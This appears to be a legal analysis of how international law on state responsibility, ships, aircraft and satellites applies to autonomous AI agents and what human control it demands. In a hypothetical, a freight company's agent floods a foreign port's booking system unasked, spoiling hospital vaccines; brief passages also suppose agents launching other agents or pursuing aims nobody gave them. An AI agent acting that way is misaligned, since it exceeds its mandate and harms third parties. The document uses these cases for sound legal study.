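# What level of human control existing international regimes demand of autonomous AI agents

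## What an AI agent is and how international law reaches it

International law has no general rule on how closely a person must control an AI agent. It has older rules on who must command a ship, pilot an aircraft or supervise a satellite, and on when a state is responsible for what others do. States wrote nearly all of these rules with human crews in mind, and lawyers now have to apply them to software that can work for days by itself. How much human control the rules require depends on what the software does, whom each rule binds, and what "control" means in that rule.

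### What an agent does

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions itself, with little or no human input at each step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual design as a general-purpose AI model that plans and reasons in a loop, with access to tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface. The user typically states the goal in ordinary language. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "goal autonomy", which stays with the user, from "solution autonomy", which passes to the agent. The agent chooses the means and changes them as it receives new information. It can use other AI systems as helpers and interact directly with outside systems, for instance to make a payment. A user may therefore get exactly the result they asked for and still be surprised by how the agent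 achieved it. Definitions vary, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects a number of competing ones, but the agent's choice of means is what causes legal problems, because it allows harmful acts that no person chose.

In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic had dozens of agents, all running its model Claude, write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They finished in eleven days, with 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. One of the human instructions in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* was to get a particular theorem "done soon". The agents proved nearly 2,700 theorems a day on average, far too many for anyone to approve one by one. This matters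 little in mathematics, where a proof checker can verify every line afterwards, but there is no such checker for an agent that books freight or moves money.

### From the agent to a state

An AI agent cannot sign a treaty or break one. Current law treats AI systems as objects, and under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty in force binds "the parties to it", which in practice means states and some international organisations. Companies are not bound either, because corporations in principle lack international legal personality, according to the article *Treaty-Following AI*. A company that smuggles endangered animals breaks the domestic law its government passed to implement the wildlife-trade treaty, not the treaty itself. Individual people are a partial exception, because international criminal law places some duties on them directly.

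International law reaches an agent mainly through a state, which can be connected to the agent in several ways. The state may run the agent through a ministry or its armed forces. It may register the craft that the agent steers, as a flag state registers a ship, or license the activity, as governments license satellite operators. Or it may host the agent on servers in its territory. If the state runs the agent, the main issue is attribution, meaning whether the agent's conduct counts as the state's own act. States that register, license or host usually have only a duty to regulate, to supervise, or to take reasonable measures against harm (due diligence).

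A state can be in breach because of something it hosts, even if someone else put it there. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) give the example of the Corfu Channel case, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1949. Albania knew, or must have known, that there were mines in its territorial waters and did nothing to warn other states. That was enough to make it responsible, whoever had laid the mines. The Vienna Convention also bars a party from invoking its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty, so if a treaty requires supervision, a national law that lets agents run unsupervised is no defence.

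### Responsibility and liability

State responsibility arises when a state breaks international law. Under the Articles drafted by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of legal experts, an act or failure to act must be attributable to the state and breach one of its international obligations. Neither damage nor intention is a general requirement. A state that promised by treaty to enact a law but did not is in breach even if nobody lost anything. Particular rules can require intention, as the Genocide Convention does. The responsible state must stop the wrongful act and make reparation.

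The Articles contain no standard of human oversight. They contain what the Commission calls secondary rules, which cover the consequences of a breach, and do not set out what states have to do. Any standard of oversight has to come from a primary rule, for example in the law of the sea or the law of outer space.

Liability, by contrast, is a duty to pay for damage, and it can exist without any breach of law. The Commission left such duties out of its Articles, noting that states sometimes have to compensate for harm from conduct that international law permits. Space law contains a duty of this kind. The state commits a wrongful act only if it then fails to pay. A victim who claims that a state supervised an agent badly has to prove that the supervision fell short of what the law required. Under a no-fault liability rule, the victim can win even if the supervision was excellent, so such a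 rule may encourage careful oversight but does not set a required level of it.

These words have two related uses that can cause confusion. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a "legal attribution gap", in which existing processes cannot establish, as fast as an agent acts, which legal person it acts for, what authority it has, and who pays for a loss. That is mostly a problem of private law, about people and companies, and a court could solve it completely without holding any state responsible. The other use comes from shipping, where a ship's master is "responsible" for safe operation. da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, calls this operational responsibility and distinguishes it from legal responsibility and liability. It describes the master's job and does not determine who pays after a collision.

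### Binding rules and codes

A treaty in force binds its parties, but a code that states adopt as guidance is not binding, however detailed it is. The International Maritime Organization's MASS Code for autonomous cargo ships, in effect since 1 July 2026, is guidance of this kind. Still, da Luz notes that practice under a voluntary code may shape what administrations and industry come to treat as reasonable.

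The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is an intermediate case, a treaty that exists but does not yet apply. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It had 21 signatories by 15 June 2026, but it enters into force only about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed a single ratification, by the European Union, which is not a member state, so the convention's obligations were not yet in force for any party.

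The line between binding and non-binding texts is under discussion. The International Law Commission formally took up non-binding international agreements in August 2023, according to a concept note by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO). The Commission was still debating draft conclusions in May 2026, judging by Oyarzábal (2026), *Statement on the Second and Third Reports on Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*.

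### Three meanings of "control"

Much of the argument about AI agents and international law goes wrong over this one word, which has three separate meanings.

Control, as a test for attributing conduct to a state, is a relation between the state and the people who act for it. Article 8 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility treats a person's conduct as the state's own if the person acts "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" that state. The usual test is effective control, which requires the state to have controlled the specific operation.

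Control in the sense of jurisdiction is legal authority over a craft. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires every state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over ships that fly its flag. Governments do this through laws, surveys and certificates. Officials do not need to know where a ship is at any given moment, and not every wrong a crew commits counts as the flag state's own.

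Operational control is a person's practical ability to direct, correct or stop a machine while it works. It depends on technical facts, such as how quickly a warning reaches the operator and whether the override works when the main system has failed.

A state's power to stop an AI agent does not by itself make the agent's acts the state's own. The rule that conduct under a state's control is that state's act uses "control" to mean directing a particular operation. If a government requires every company on its territory to fit its agents with an off switch that an official can press, an official who never uses the switch has not directed anything the agents did. If the power to stop an agent were enough, adopting this safety rule would make every private agent's acts the government's own, and the government could avoid that by adopting no such rule.

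*Treaty-Following AI* makes a more careful argument of this type for agents that states deploy. It counts a state's ability to halt an agent immediately, and the agent's dependence on the state's computing infrastructure, as grounds for effective control. The argument has some support in the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding text on cyber operations, which mentions the power to order activities to stop. The article concedes that this control differs from the control states have over human agents. But in the cases it discusses, the state's instructions to the agent are a firmer basis for attribution than the ability to halt it, and Article 8 lists instructions separately from control.

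A state can be responsible for what a machine does even if no person controlled it. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) explains that if a state's own organ deploys the system, the conduct is the state's, regardless of what carried out the individual action. Autonomy does make the responsibility of individual people less clear, but that is a separate question.

### Four degrees of human involvement

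The regimes for ships, aircraft, satellites and weapons place people in different positions towards the machine. Four degrees of involvement cover them.

1. Approving each act. The agent prepares an action and waits, and nothing happens until a person agrees.
2. Monitoring with power to override. The agent acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, correct it or take over.
3. Authorising in advance and supervising. A person fixes the goal and the limits beforehand, lets the agent work within them and checks that it stays there. Nobody need see any particular act.
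4. Answering for results without any control. A person, company or state bears the consequences of an act that it had no means of influencing.

The order reflects how closely a person takes part, not how much protection the person provides. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), following a taxonomy by Baum and Laux, treats approval and monitoring as different in kind. An approver is part of the process, because there is no output without approval, while a monitor stands outside the process and can correct it. On this account, only the monitor exercises oversight in the proper sense. An approver who routinely clicks "yes" provides no oversight. This seems right as a warning but perhaps too strict as a definition, because an approver who reads each request and sometimes refuses is plainly doing something useful.

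The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" are too loose to replace the four degrees. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to three traditions: aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person's responses can also serve as training data. "On the loop" means monitoring in the study of oversight work, but *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, uses it for a person who sets limits in advance and supervises what happens within them. The Fermat run was closer to this second meaning, with a goal given at the start and occasional comments about priorities.

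Technical scales of autonomy also fit only in part. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user, from "operator" to "observer". The agent asks an "approver" for input only when it gets stuck, reaches a high-risk state or meets an action that needs consent, not before every act. An "observer" can only read activity logs and press an emergency off switch. The scale has no level for a party that answers for an agent without controlling it, because that is a legal position and not a way of using a product. This position can also exist alongside the others, as when a company supervises its agent but a state that never saw the agent has to pay for the damage.

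### A worked example

A single agent's supply chain often spans several countries. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that cross-border harm is built into AI supply chains, while liability regimes stop at the border. Knowledge is also divided along the chain. According to Reed and colleagues, the developer is aware of the model's known failure modes but not of how others will use it, and the user, who does know this, may never hear of those failure modes.

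In a hypothetical case, a freight company in state A deploys an agent to find and book the cheapest routes for its cargo. The agent runs on servers the company rents in state B and uses a model licensed from a developer in state C who knows nothing of the freight task. An employee in A set the goal and a spending limit, and can read the agent's log and switch the agent off.

One night the agent tries to secure berths at a port in state D by sending the port's booking system many thousands of requests. Nobody told it to do this or approved it. The system goes down for nine hours, refrigerated containers stand without power on the quay, and a consignment of vaccines for a hospital in D spoils. The employee reads the log the next morning. No government ran the agent, gave instructions to the company or knew what the agent was doing.

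## When an agent's conduct counts as the act of a state

The port in state D cannot attribute its nine lost hours to state A, because international law does not normally treat a private company's conduct as the act of a state. The conduct would be attributed to A if its navy had launched the agent, or if a ministry had hired the company and told it to secure the berths. The rules for such cases are in the Articles on State Responsibility, most of which courts and governments accept as customary law. For a state's own bodies, attribution depends on who used the agent and in what capacity. How closely anyone controlled the agent is decisive only when it belongs to someone outside the state.

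### Attribution and breach

Article 2 sets two independent conditions for a wrongful act, attribution and breach. Attribution establishes only whose act it was, so an act can be attributed to a state and still be lawful. For example, if a navy's agent orders fuel for a frigate, each order is a lawful act of the state.

When AI is involved, a breach of international law can be harder to establish than the attribution of the conduct to a state. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, imagines an automated weapon system that guards a military base near a front line. Villagers fleeing an armed group approach the base after dark, carrying machetes for protection, and ignore the lights and audio warnings. The system classes them as attackers. In one version the commander asks sentries to confirm the threat and then authorises fire, and in the other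 the system fires by itself. Either way, the state's armed forces have attacked civilians. It is unsettled whether an honest and reasonable mistake of this kind violates the rule that forces must distinguish civilians from combatants. Pacholska finds modest support in case law for the view that directing an attack implies some intent, which such a mistake could negate. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, takes the opposite view for many of the relevant rules, including the ban on attacking civilians. If Pacholska's reading of the cases is right, a state might escape responsibility for the machine's error, just as it might for a human sentry's.

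### State organs and the bodies a state empowers

Article 4 attributes to the state the conduct of all its organs, whatever their rank, including ministries, courts, parliaments, armed forces and town councils. Domestic law usually determines which bodies are organs. A body that domestic law calls private can still count as an organ if it acts in "complete dependence" on the state and is merely its instrument.

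Samuli Haataja's chapter in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021) applies this rule to software that acts without real-time human control, and compares two systems. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is believed to have damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at the Iranian nuclear facility at Natanz. It worked inside a closed network, with all its functions in its own code, and behaved as its developers had planned. Mayhem won a 2016 contest held by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, in which programs defended their own software and attacked their rivals' while no human could intervene. Its strategic decisions "often surprised" its developers. Under Article 4, if a state organ uses either kind of software, the conduct of the officials who procured, programmed or launched it is the state's conduct, whether or not they could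 predict each step.

NotPetya, malicious software released in 2017, spread by itself beyond Ukraine and did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries, according to Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*. In 2020 the US Department of Justice indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. If the indictment is right about who released NotPetya, the release was an act of Russia, even though no officer chose most of the victims.

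Article 5 extends attribution to people and companies outside the government whom the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a security firm that runs a prison or an airline with immigration powers. It covers only the use of those powers. In the International Law Commission's example of a railway company with police powers, the company's policing is conduct of the state, but its ticket sales are not. By the same logic, if a statute lets a company decide visa applications and the company gives the work to an AI agent, a refusal by the agent is an act of the state. If the agent also negotiates the rent for the company's offices, Article 5 does not attribute those negotiations to the state.

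Under Article 7, the conduct of a state organ or empowered body remains the state's "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions", provided that it acts in its official capacity. The standard illustration is the Caire case of 1929. Mexican soldiers tried to extort money from Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman who ran a boarding house in Mexico City. When this failed, they took him to their barracks and later killed him. Mexico was responsible whether or not a superior wanted this, because the men wore uniform and used army premises, and so acted with the apparent authority of the state.

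When an official uses software, Haataja asks whether the official acted with apparent state authority in using it, not whether the software went beyond its task. His example is an official who secretly alters Stuxnet to disrupt a company that competes with the official's family business. In principle this is private conduct and not attributable to the state, but the victim would see an operation run over infrastructure it associates with the government and would have good reason to treat it as official. Similarly, if a state empowers a contractor to protect government networks by passive means only, and the contractor hacks back at an intruder, the hacking is attributable because it was incidental to defending the networks. If the contractor also adds a ransom function to enrich itself, the use of that function is not attributable.

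Under Articles 4, 5 and 7, an act can be attributed to a state even if nobody controlled, foresaw or wanted it. A ministry that lets its agent run unwatched for a month is as exposed to attribution as one that approves every action. These Articles therefore require no particular level of human oversight, but they make the state answer for the results however much control its officials had.

Establishing the facts can still be very hard. Malik and colleagues point out that no public record has surfaced of who authorised Stuxnet. They also cite the Tallinn Manual 2.0, under which an operation's origin in government infrastructure is usually not enough evidence to attribute it to a state. Investigators would have even less evidence if an agent ran on rented servers in a third country.

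### Private actors under a state's instructions or control

Article 8 covers people and groups who hold no official position but act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of these is enough. Instructions create a link to the state at the moment they are given, while control is a continuing link. Direction lies in between. James Crawford, who led the Commission's final work on the Articles, thought it implied a continuing period of instruction, but courts have tended to treat direction and control together.

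Three judgments have shaped the meaning of control. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered US support for the contras, rebels who were fighting the Nicaraguan government. The Court found that the United States had financed, trained, equipped and organised the contras, and had helped to select targets and plan operations. But it did not attribute their violations of humanitarian law to the United States, because the contras could have committed them without US control. Attribution would have required the United States to have effective control of the operations in which the violations occurred. The Court did attribute to the United States the acts of a smaller group, who had laid mines in Nicaraguan ports on the instructions and in the pay of a US agency. It also held the United States responsible for its own conduct in arming and training the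 contras, which broke the rule against intervention.

The Appeals Chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in *Tadić* (1999). Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, was on trial for crimes against civilians in north-western Bosnia. Some of the charges depended on whether the war there was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on behalf of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. The judges held that overall control by the state was enough for an organised, hierarchical armed group. The state had to finance and equip the group and help organise, coordinate or plan its military actions, but it did not have to issue instructions for each operation. The judges found that Yugoslavia had overall control of the Bosnian Serb army. For individuals and unorganised groups, they still required specific instructions or public approval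 after the event.

The International Court of Justice rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility in the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007). Bosnia argued that Serbia was responsible for the massacre at Srebrenica in July 1995, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys. Serbia had given those forces money and other support, and had paid some of their officers. The Court found that the forces were not completely dependent on Serbia, and that Serbia had neither instructed them to commit the massacre nor had effective control of the operation. It accepted that overall control might be suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international, but thought that using it to decide responsibility stretched the link between a state and the conduct almost to breaking point. The Court did not attribute the genocide to Serbia, but held Serbia responsible for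 failing to prevent it and to punish those who committed it.

Effective control is therefore the generally accepted test, but courts have not settled how large the controlled "operation" may be. Haataja describes a similar uncertainty about instructions. The Court in *Bosnian Genocide* required instructions for each operation in which violations occurred. Crawford thought that if a state gave general instructions and left the method open, acts incidental to the task might be attributable to it. AI agents make this problem common, because their users normally state a goal and leave the method to the software. If an agent works for a month on one assignment, a court could treat the whole month as the operation, or only the night on which something went wrong.

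### A company's agent at work for a ministry

Suppose the health ministry of state A hires the freight company to bring in vaccines, and the company's agent again floods the port's booking system in D. The ministry does not run the agent, and a transport contract does not give the company governmental authority, so attribution depends on Article 8.

If the contract fixes only the quantity and the delivery date, and the ministry pays the bills and reads a weekly report, its involvement meets neither test of control. Money and general support fall short even of overall control. D could still rely on A's instructions and argue, following Crawford, that aggressive booking was incidental to the task of getting vaccines delivered by Friday. A would reply that it had ordered a delivery, not an operation against a foreign computer system. A seems to have the better argument, but its argument would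 be much weaker if the ministry had told the company to get the berths by any means.

Now suppose that ministry staff join the company's planning meetings, choose the ports and review the agent's schedule each morning. This resembles overall control, since the ministry pays for the work and helps to plan it. But the judges in *Tadić* designed that test for armed groups, and a court would have to extend it to a commercial company. Effective control would still require the ministry to have run the booking operation in which the agent sent the requests. As in *Nicaragua*, planning the wider campaign is not enough.

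Finally, suppose that an official orders the attempt on the port, decides when it should start and tells the company to keep the agent running as the requests increase. This is a strong case of both instruction and effective control, even if the official does not know how many requests the agent is sending. Haataja argues that if the state had effective control of the company when the company programmed and deployed the software, the software's later effects are also attributable to the state, even if the state cannot access the software while it runs.

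Attribution of conduct that goes beyond the assigned task is narrower under Article 8 than it is for state organs, because Article 7 does not apply to Article 8. The Commission's commentary distinguishes conduct "really incidental to the mission" from conduct clearly beyond it. The Tallinn Manual gives an example of each. If a state authorises a company to attack another state's industrial control systems and the malware spreads to a third state, the damage there is attributable to the authorising state. If the company uses malware built for that mission against a different state for its own reasons, that conduct is not attributable to the authorising state.

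Haataja treats nearly all unexpected behaviour by software as attributable to the state, reasoning that a program cannot act contrary to its programming and so always serves the goal people gave it. This is persuasive for Stuxnet but less so for machine-learning systems, which derive their behaviour from data instead of following explicit instructions. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, notes that such systems can behave unexpectedly. If an agent came to pursue an aim that nobody had given it, a court applying Article 8 would have to decide whether the result was still incidental to the mission. This question would not arise if the agent were a ministry's own.

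Even in the clearest version, D would have to name an obligation that A had breached. Lawyers disagree about how serious a cyber operation must be before it violates another state's sovereignty or the rule against intervention, and one that takes a booking system down for nine hours might not be serious enough.

### Adoption after the event

Under Article 11, private conduct becomes the state's own "if and to the extent that" the state "acknowledges and adopts" it. The best-known example is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The militants who stormed the building were not at first acting for Iran, but the Iranian leadership then endorsed the occupation and decided to maintain it. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held that this had made the continuing detention of the hostages an act of Iran.

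A state must do more than approve of a private actor's conduct to adopt it. If A's minister says that it was good to see the vaccines arrive, A has not adopted any conduct. But if the government decides that the company's agent should go on blocking other ships' bookings until D releases the cargo, the blockade is probably A's act from then on. A state can also adopt only part of what a private actor did.

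*Treaty-Following AI* leaves open whether a state could adopt an agent's conduct in advance, through a declaration or a treaty clause. It also suggests that a state might tacitly endorse the conduct by publicly approving of it or by continuing to supply the agent with computing power. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with Haataja's chapter, which requires explicit adoption and does not count toleration. A government might keep supplying computing power without having noticed what the agent did with it.

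### Why Article 4 fits a state's own systems

Malik and colleagues argue that Article 8 is the wrong basis for attribution when a state's own forces field an autonomous weapon or military software. A military cyber command is an organ of the state, so Article 4 already covers its conduct. Some writers use Article 8 because its language of instructions and control seems to suit a machine, but it concerns actors outside the state. Under the demanding *Nicaragua* test that comes with Article 8, a victim would have to prove that the state had effective control of its own weapon, and the state could defend itself by showing how little control it had.

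Article 7, which covers acts that exceed a state's instructions, also does not extend to conduct attributed under Article 8. Boutin suggests that if future systems became so independent that their acts had only a weak link to any human conduct, they could count as agents acting under the state's direction or control, and Article 7 could then cover acts that exceed their instructions. Gaeta points out that Article 7 applies only to organs and other bodies with official functions, so it could not cover such agents. Boutin is also uneasy about the proposal because it implies that a machine is an independent agent, which lends support to the idea that AI systems could have legal personality.

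The argument for Article 4 seems decisive when a state's own forces use the system. Article 4 gives the victim less to prove, and it fits the facts, because soldiers or officials used a piece of equipment. Article 8 remains relevant to contractors, militias and volunteers.

### The objection that only humans can act for a state

A more basic objection is that the Articles do not cover conduct by machines. In its commentary on Article 2, the Commission explains that a state cannot act by itself, and that its acts "must involve some action or omission" by people. Organs, entities and groups all consist of people. On this view, if a machine selects an action that no person selected, there is no human conduct to attribute and so no act of the state.

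Boutin accepts that state responsibility requires human conduct that caused or helped to cause the breach, but argues that states face no "responsibility gap", although the relevant conduct is often that of the decision-maker rather than the operator. She considers four situations. When an operator directly controls a system, such as a visual aid that recognises objects, the operator's conduct is enough. When a system works by itself once activated, as some air defences do, an operator with seconds to abort has little real influence, and the relevant conduct is that of the people who decided to deploy the system and set its limits. When software recommends targets and a person approves them, the approval may be superficial, so responsibility again rests on the decision to adopt the tool. She turns to Article 8 only for an imagined future system with a will of its own.

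Gaeta rejects the requirement of causation. The Commission based its rules of attribution on the reports of Roberto Ago, who described attribution as a "normative" operation that has nothing to do with natural causality. A rule of law assigns the conduct to the state because the person was performing a function of the state. A soldier who launches an attack with an autonomous weapon performs such a function, so the attack is attributable to the state wherever the weapon goes. Gaeta also finds Boutin's cases inconsistent. If deciding to deploy an air defence system is close enough to the harm, it is difficult to see why deciding to deploy a more independent system should be too remote.

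Pacholska agrees that for existing weapons the state always remains responsible, through the commander who authorises their use. For hypothetical weapons that could change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework, she proposes that the law treat the system itself as a state agent, similar to an organ. *Treaty-Following AI* reports that she supports this with the *Reparation for Injuries* opinion, in which the International Court of Justice defined an agent of the United Nations very broadly, as any person through whom the organisation acts. Pacholska sees nothing in this definition that excludes an artefact. The word "person" is an obvious difficulty, although Haataja notes that Articles 4 and 5 also use the word "entity", which need not refer to anything with legal status. He sees little conceptual difficulty in applying it to software.

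A simpler reply is that the commentary requires an act of the state to *involve* some human action or omission, which *Treaty-Following AI* notes is looser than requiring every part of the act to be human. A person who deploys, configures or instructs an agent provides the human involvement. On this reading, the objection fails for practically every agent that governments use today, whether or not a machine can be an organ of the state.

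The objection has more force where no official made any relevant choice. Suppose a company's agent breaks into a ministry's mail system and, unnoticed, sends threats to a foreign government. The messages look official, but nobody acting for the state sent or ordered them, and attributing them to the state would make it responsible for the acts of an intruder. If officials noticed and did nothing, their omission could be attributable to the state. The case is harder when a ministry's own agent starts a second agent without being asked. A human still launched the first agent on the state's behalf, so Gaeta's reasoning would also cover the second, though no international court has yet ruled on such a chain.

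States have not resolved, in the talks on autonomous weapons, when a weapon's conduct counts as the act of a state. The expert group's 2022 report confirmed that a state is responsible for every one of its internationally wrongful acts involving such weapons. This is true but nearly circular, because it assumes that the act was the state's.

### Four constructions of an agent's legal status

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build agents that refuse any action contrary to a designated treaty, so it must also address what happens if such an agent breaks the treaty anyway. Unlike Boutin and Gaeta, it says that current law may leave a gap, and it compares four legal constructions that could close it.

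States could negotiate a special regime on responsibility or liability for their AI agents, as they did for damage by space objects. It would take precedence over the Articles, which apply only where no special rule does. Pacholska has raised the possibility of borrowing from domestic laws that make owners strictly liable for their animals. Such a regime could compensate victims without proof of a breach, but according to the article, it would take too long to provide clarity.

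A bolder approach would give agents international legal personality, so that they would owe duties themselves. International organisations and the Holy See are among the precedents for extending personality beyond states. But these consist of human beings, and even companies in principle lack such personality. The article's main concern is that a separate legal person would blur the responsibility of the state that deployed it. A victim might then have a valid claim against software that has no money to pay it.

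Domestic personality is more feasible. A state could make its agents legal persons under its own law and designate them as organs or empowered entities, which would bring them under Articles 4, 5 and 7. Legal systems have granted some form of personality to ships, temples and idols, and in 2016 a European Parliament committee report suggested making advanced robots "electronic persons", which drew considerable criticism. Haataja examines whether a state could avoid responsibility this way, much as it might set up a company to take the blame. He concludes that it could not, because attribution depends on the agent's actual relationship with the state. Registering agents would even help victims by showing whose agent had acted. But granting agents personality would involve a contested change in domestic law that attribution does not require.

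*Treaty-Following AI* prefers to treat the agent as a tool without legal personality, whose conduct existing rules attribute to the state that deploys it. Under the article's approach, attribution could rest on the agent's complete dependence on the state, the state's instructions or effective control, or the state's adoption of the agent's conduct. This approach is sensible, but the argument from dependence is too broad. Every agent needs computing power and a task to run, so every agent depends completely on whoever supplies them. A test of complete dependence therefore could not distinguish one agent from another, although the International Court of Justice meant it to identify the rare organisations that are private in name only.

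The difficulty arises because the paper calls the agent a tool but then applies the test a lawyer would apply to a militia. If the agent is a tool, the conduct to attribute is that of the official or contractor who used it. Gaeta's account requires nothing more for systems run by state organs, and under it Article 8 applies to the contractor, not the software.

### Does the rule reward looser control?

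Article 8 gives governments a reason not to control private agents too closely, because control can lead to attribution. The Tallinn Manual treats merely providing malware to a private group as general support, which is not effective control. A government could therefore give a hacking group a capable agent, say nothing about targets and avoid having the group's attacks attributed to it. If its officials reviewed each target and vetoed the worst ones, they might prevent a great deal of harm, but the state would come closer to being responsible for the remaining attacks.

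The objection does not apply to a state's own agents, because under Article 4 a ministry cannot reduce the state's responsibility by supervising its software less. Gaeta warns that if attribution depended on a causal link to human conduct, armed forces could blame an unlawful attack on a program nobody can explain. That excuse would be stronger for more opaque weapons. This is a good practical reason to prefer her reading to Boutin's.

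A government can't reliably avoid responsibility by hiring a contractor and not supervising the work. Instructions are a separate ground for attribution from control, so a ministry that sets a contractor a broad goal may have to answer for acts incidental to that goal. The broader the goal, the more acts a victim can plausibly call incidental.

Ordinary regulation, such as requiring an off switch, is far below the threshold because it does not direct any particular operation. *Nicaragua* supports this, even though the Tallinn Manual mentions the power to order an operation to stop, because the Court required actual control of the operations in question. A state that avoids such control still has its own duties. The Court did not attribute the genocide to Serbia but held that Serbia had failed to prevent it, and considered how much influence Serbia had over the killers in assessing that failure.

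Replacing effective control with overall control would not remove a government's incentive to stay uninvolved. The change would cover more governments that work through proxies, but attribution would begin at a lower level of involvement. A ministry that joined a contractor's planning meetings to keep the contractor's agents safe could become responsible for everything those agents did, while a ministry that only paid the invoices would not.

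*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that a future treaty could make each party responsible for any violation of its terms by AI agents operating from that party's territory. Responsibility would not depend on control, so governments would have no reason to ignore what the agents do. But they would also be responsible for agents they had never heard of, so most may be unwilling to sign.

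## What a state owes for ships, aircraft and agents it does not run

A state has duties over some conduct that is not attributable to it, as Serbia had a duty to prevent the killings at Srebrenica. Such duties will often matter more than attribution for AI agents that private companies run. A state that registers a ship, an aircraft or a satellite takes on specific duties for that craft wherever it goes. For other activities under its authority, a state owes due diligence, meaning it must take reasonable measures to prevent harm by actors it does not control. AI agents have no international register, so a state's duties for them rest on due diligence, and governments disagree about how far that covers harm done by software.

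### How registration picks a state

No state has territory on the high seas or in orbit, so jurisdiction over a craft there must rest on something other than location. For ships, Part VII, Section 1 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) sets the rules. Article 91 lets every state set its own conditions for granting nationality to ships, and a ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it is entitled to fly. There must be a "genuine link" between the ship and that state, but the Convention does not define the term. Under Article 92, a ship sails under one flag only and, with few exceptions, is subject to that state's exclusive jurisdiction on the high seas. It can't change flags during a voyage unless its ownership or registry really changes. Other states may treat a ship that switches between flags for convenience as having no nationality.

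Articles 17 to 21 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, do the same for aircraft. An aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it, but the Convention does not require a genuine link between the two. An aircraft cannot have two valid registrations at once, though it can move from one register to another. National law governs both registration and transfer. On international flights, the aircraft must carry its nationality and registration marks. The state of registry must tell any other state that asks who owns a particular aircraft.

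Satellite owners have less choice about where to register. Under the Registration Convention of 1975, only a "launching state" can register a space object, meaning one that launches it, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If several states qualify, they must agree on one. That state enters the object in its own register and gives the UN Secretary-General basic information, such as the launch date, orbit and general function. The Outer Space Treaty gives the registering state jurisdiction and control over the object, but which state must supervise a private satellite's AI is a separate, disputed question.

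A shipowner can therefore register a ship in almost any country, but only a state that had a part in a satellite's launch can register the satellite. Anyone designing a register for AI agents would have to choose between these approaches.

### Dividing the work under Article 83 bis

The state of registry is sometimes badly placed to supervise an aircraft. An airline may lease an aircraft registered in another country and fly it for years without landing there. The aviation journalist Learmount called such cross-border leasing a "regulatory nightmare". Under the original Chicago Convention, the state of registry still had to make sure the aircraft followed the rules of the air (Article 12), license its radio equipment (Article 30), certify its airworthiness (Article 31) and license its crew (Article 32(a)).

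Article 83 bis, adopted by the members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in 1980 and in force since 1997, lets the two states divide this work. When an operator based in one member state uses an aircraft registered in another under a lease, charter or similar arrangement, the state of registry can agree to transfer all or part of its functions under those four Articles to the operator's state. It is then no longer responsible for the functions it transfers, but remains responsible for the rest. The transfer binds other member states only once the parties have registered the agreement with ICAO's Council and it is public, or once one of them has notified those states directly.

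The hypothetical freight agent presents a similar problem. A company in state A used the agent, which ran on servers in B with a model from C and shut down a port's booking system in D. A can order the company to change the agent's instructions, B can have the servers switched off, and C can require the developer to correct the model. Under an agreement modelled on Article 83 bis, A could keep the licensing of the company and B could take charge of emergency shutdown. The states could publish the agreement so that D knew whom to call in an emergency. Giving each function to one state is better than a vague shared responsibility in which each of the three waits for the others to act.

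But Article 83 bis transfers duties that the state of registry already has. AI agents have no state of registry, so there is nothing yet to transfer. States would first have to agree which state holds the duties by default.

### What "jurisdiction and control" requires

Article 94 of UNCLOS requires a flag state to exercise effective jurisdiction and control over its ships in administrative, technical and social matters. The state must keep a register of ships and apply its own law to each ship and its crew. It must have qualified surveyors inspect ships before registration and at intervals afterwards, and ensure that each ship has a qualified master. If another state reports that control has failed, the flag state must investigate. It must also hold an inquiry into serious accidents on the high seas that harm another state's nationals, ships or installations, or the marine environment.

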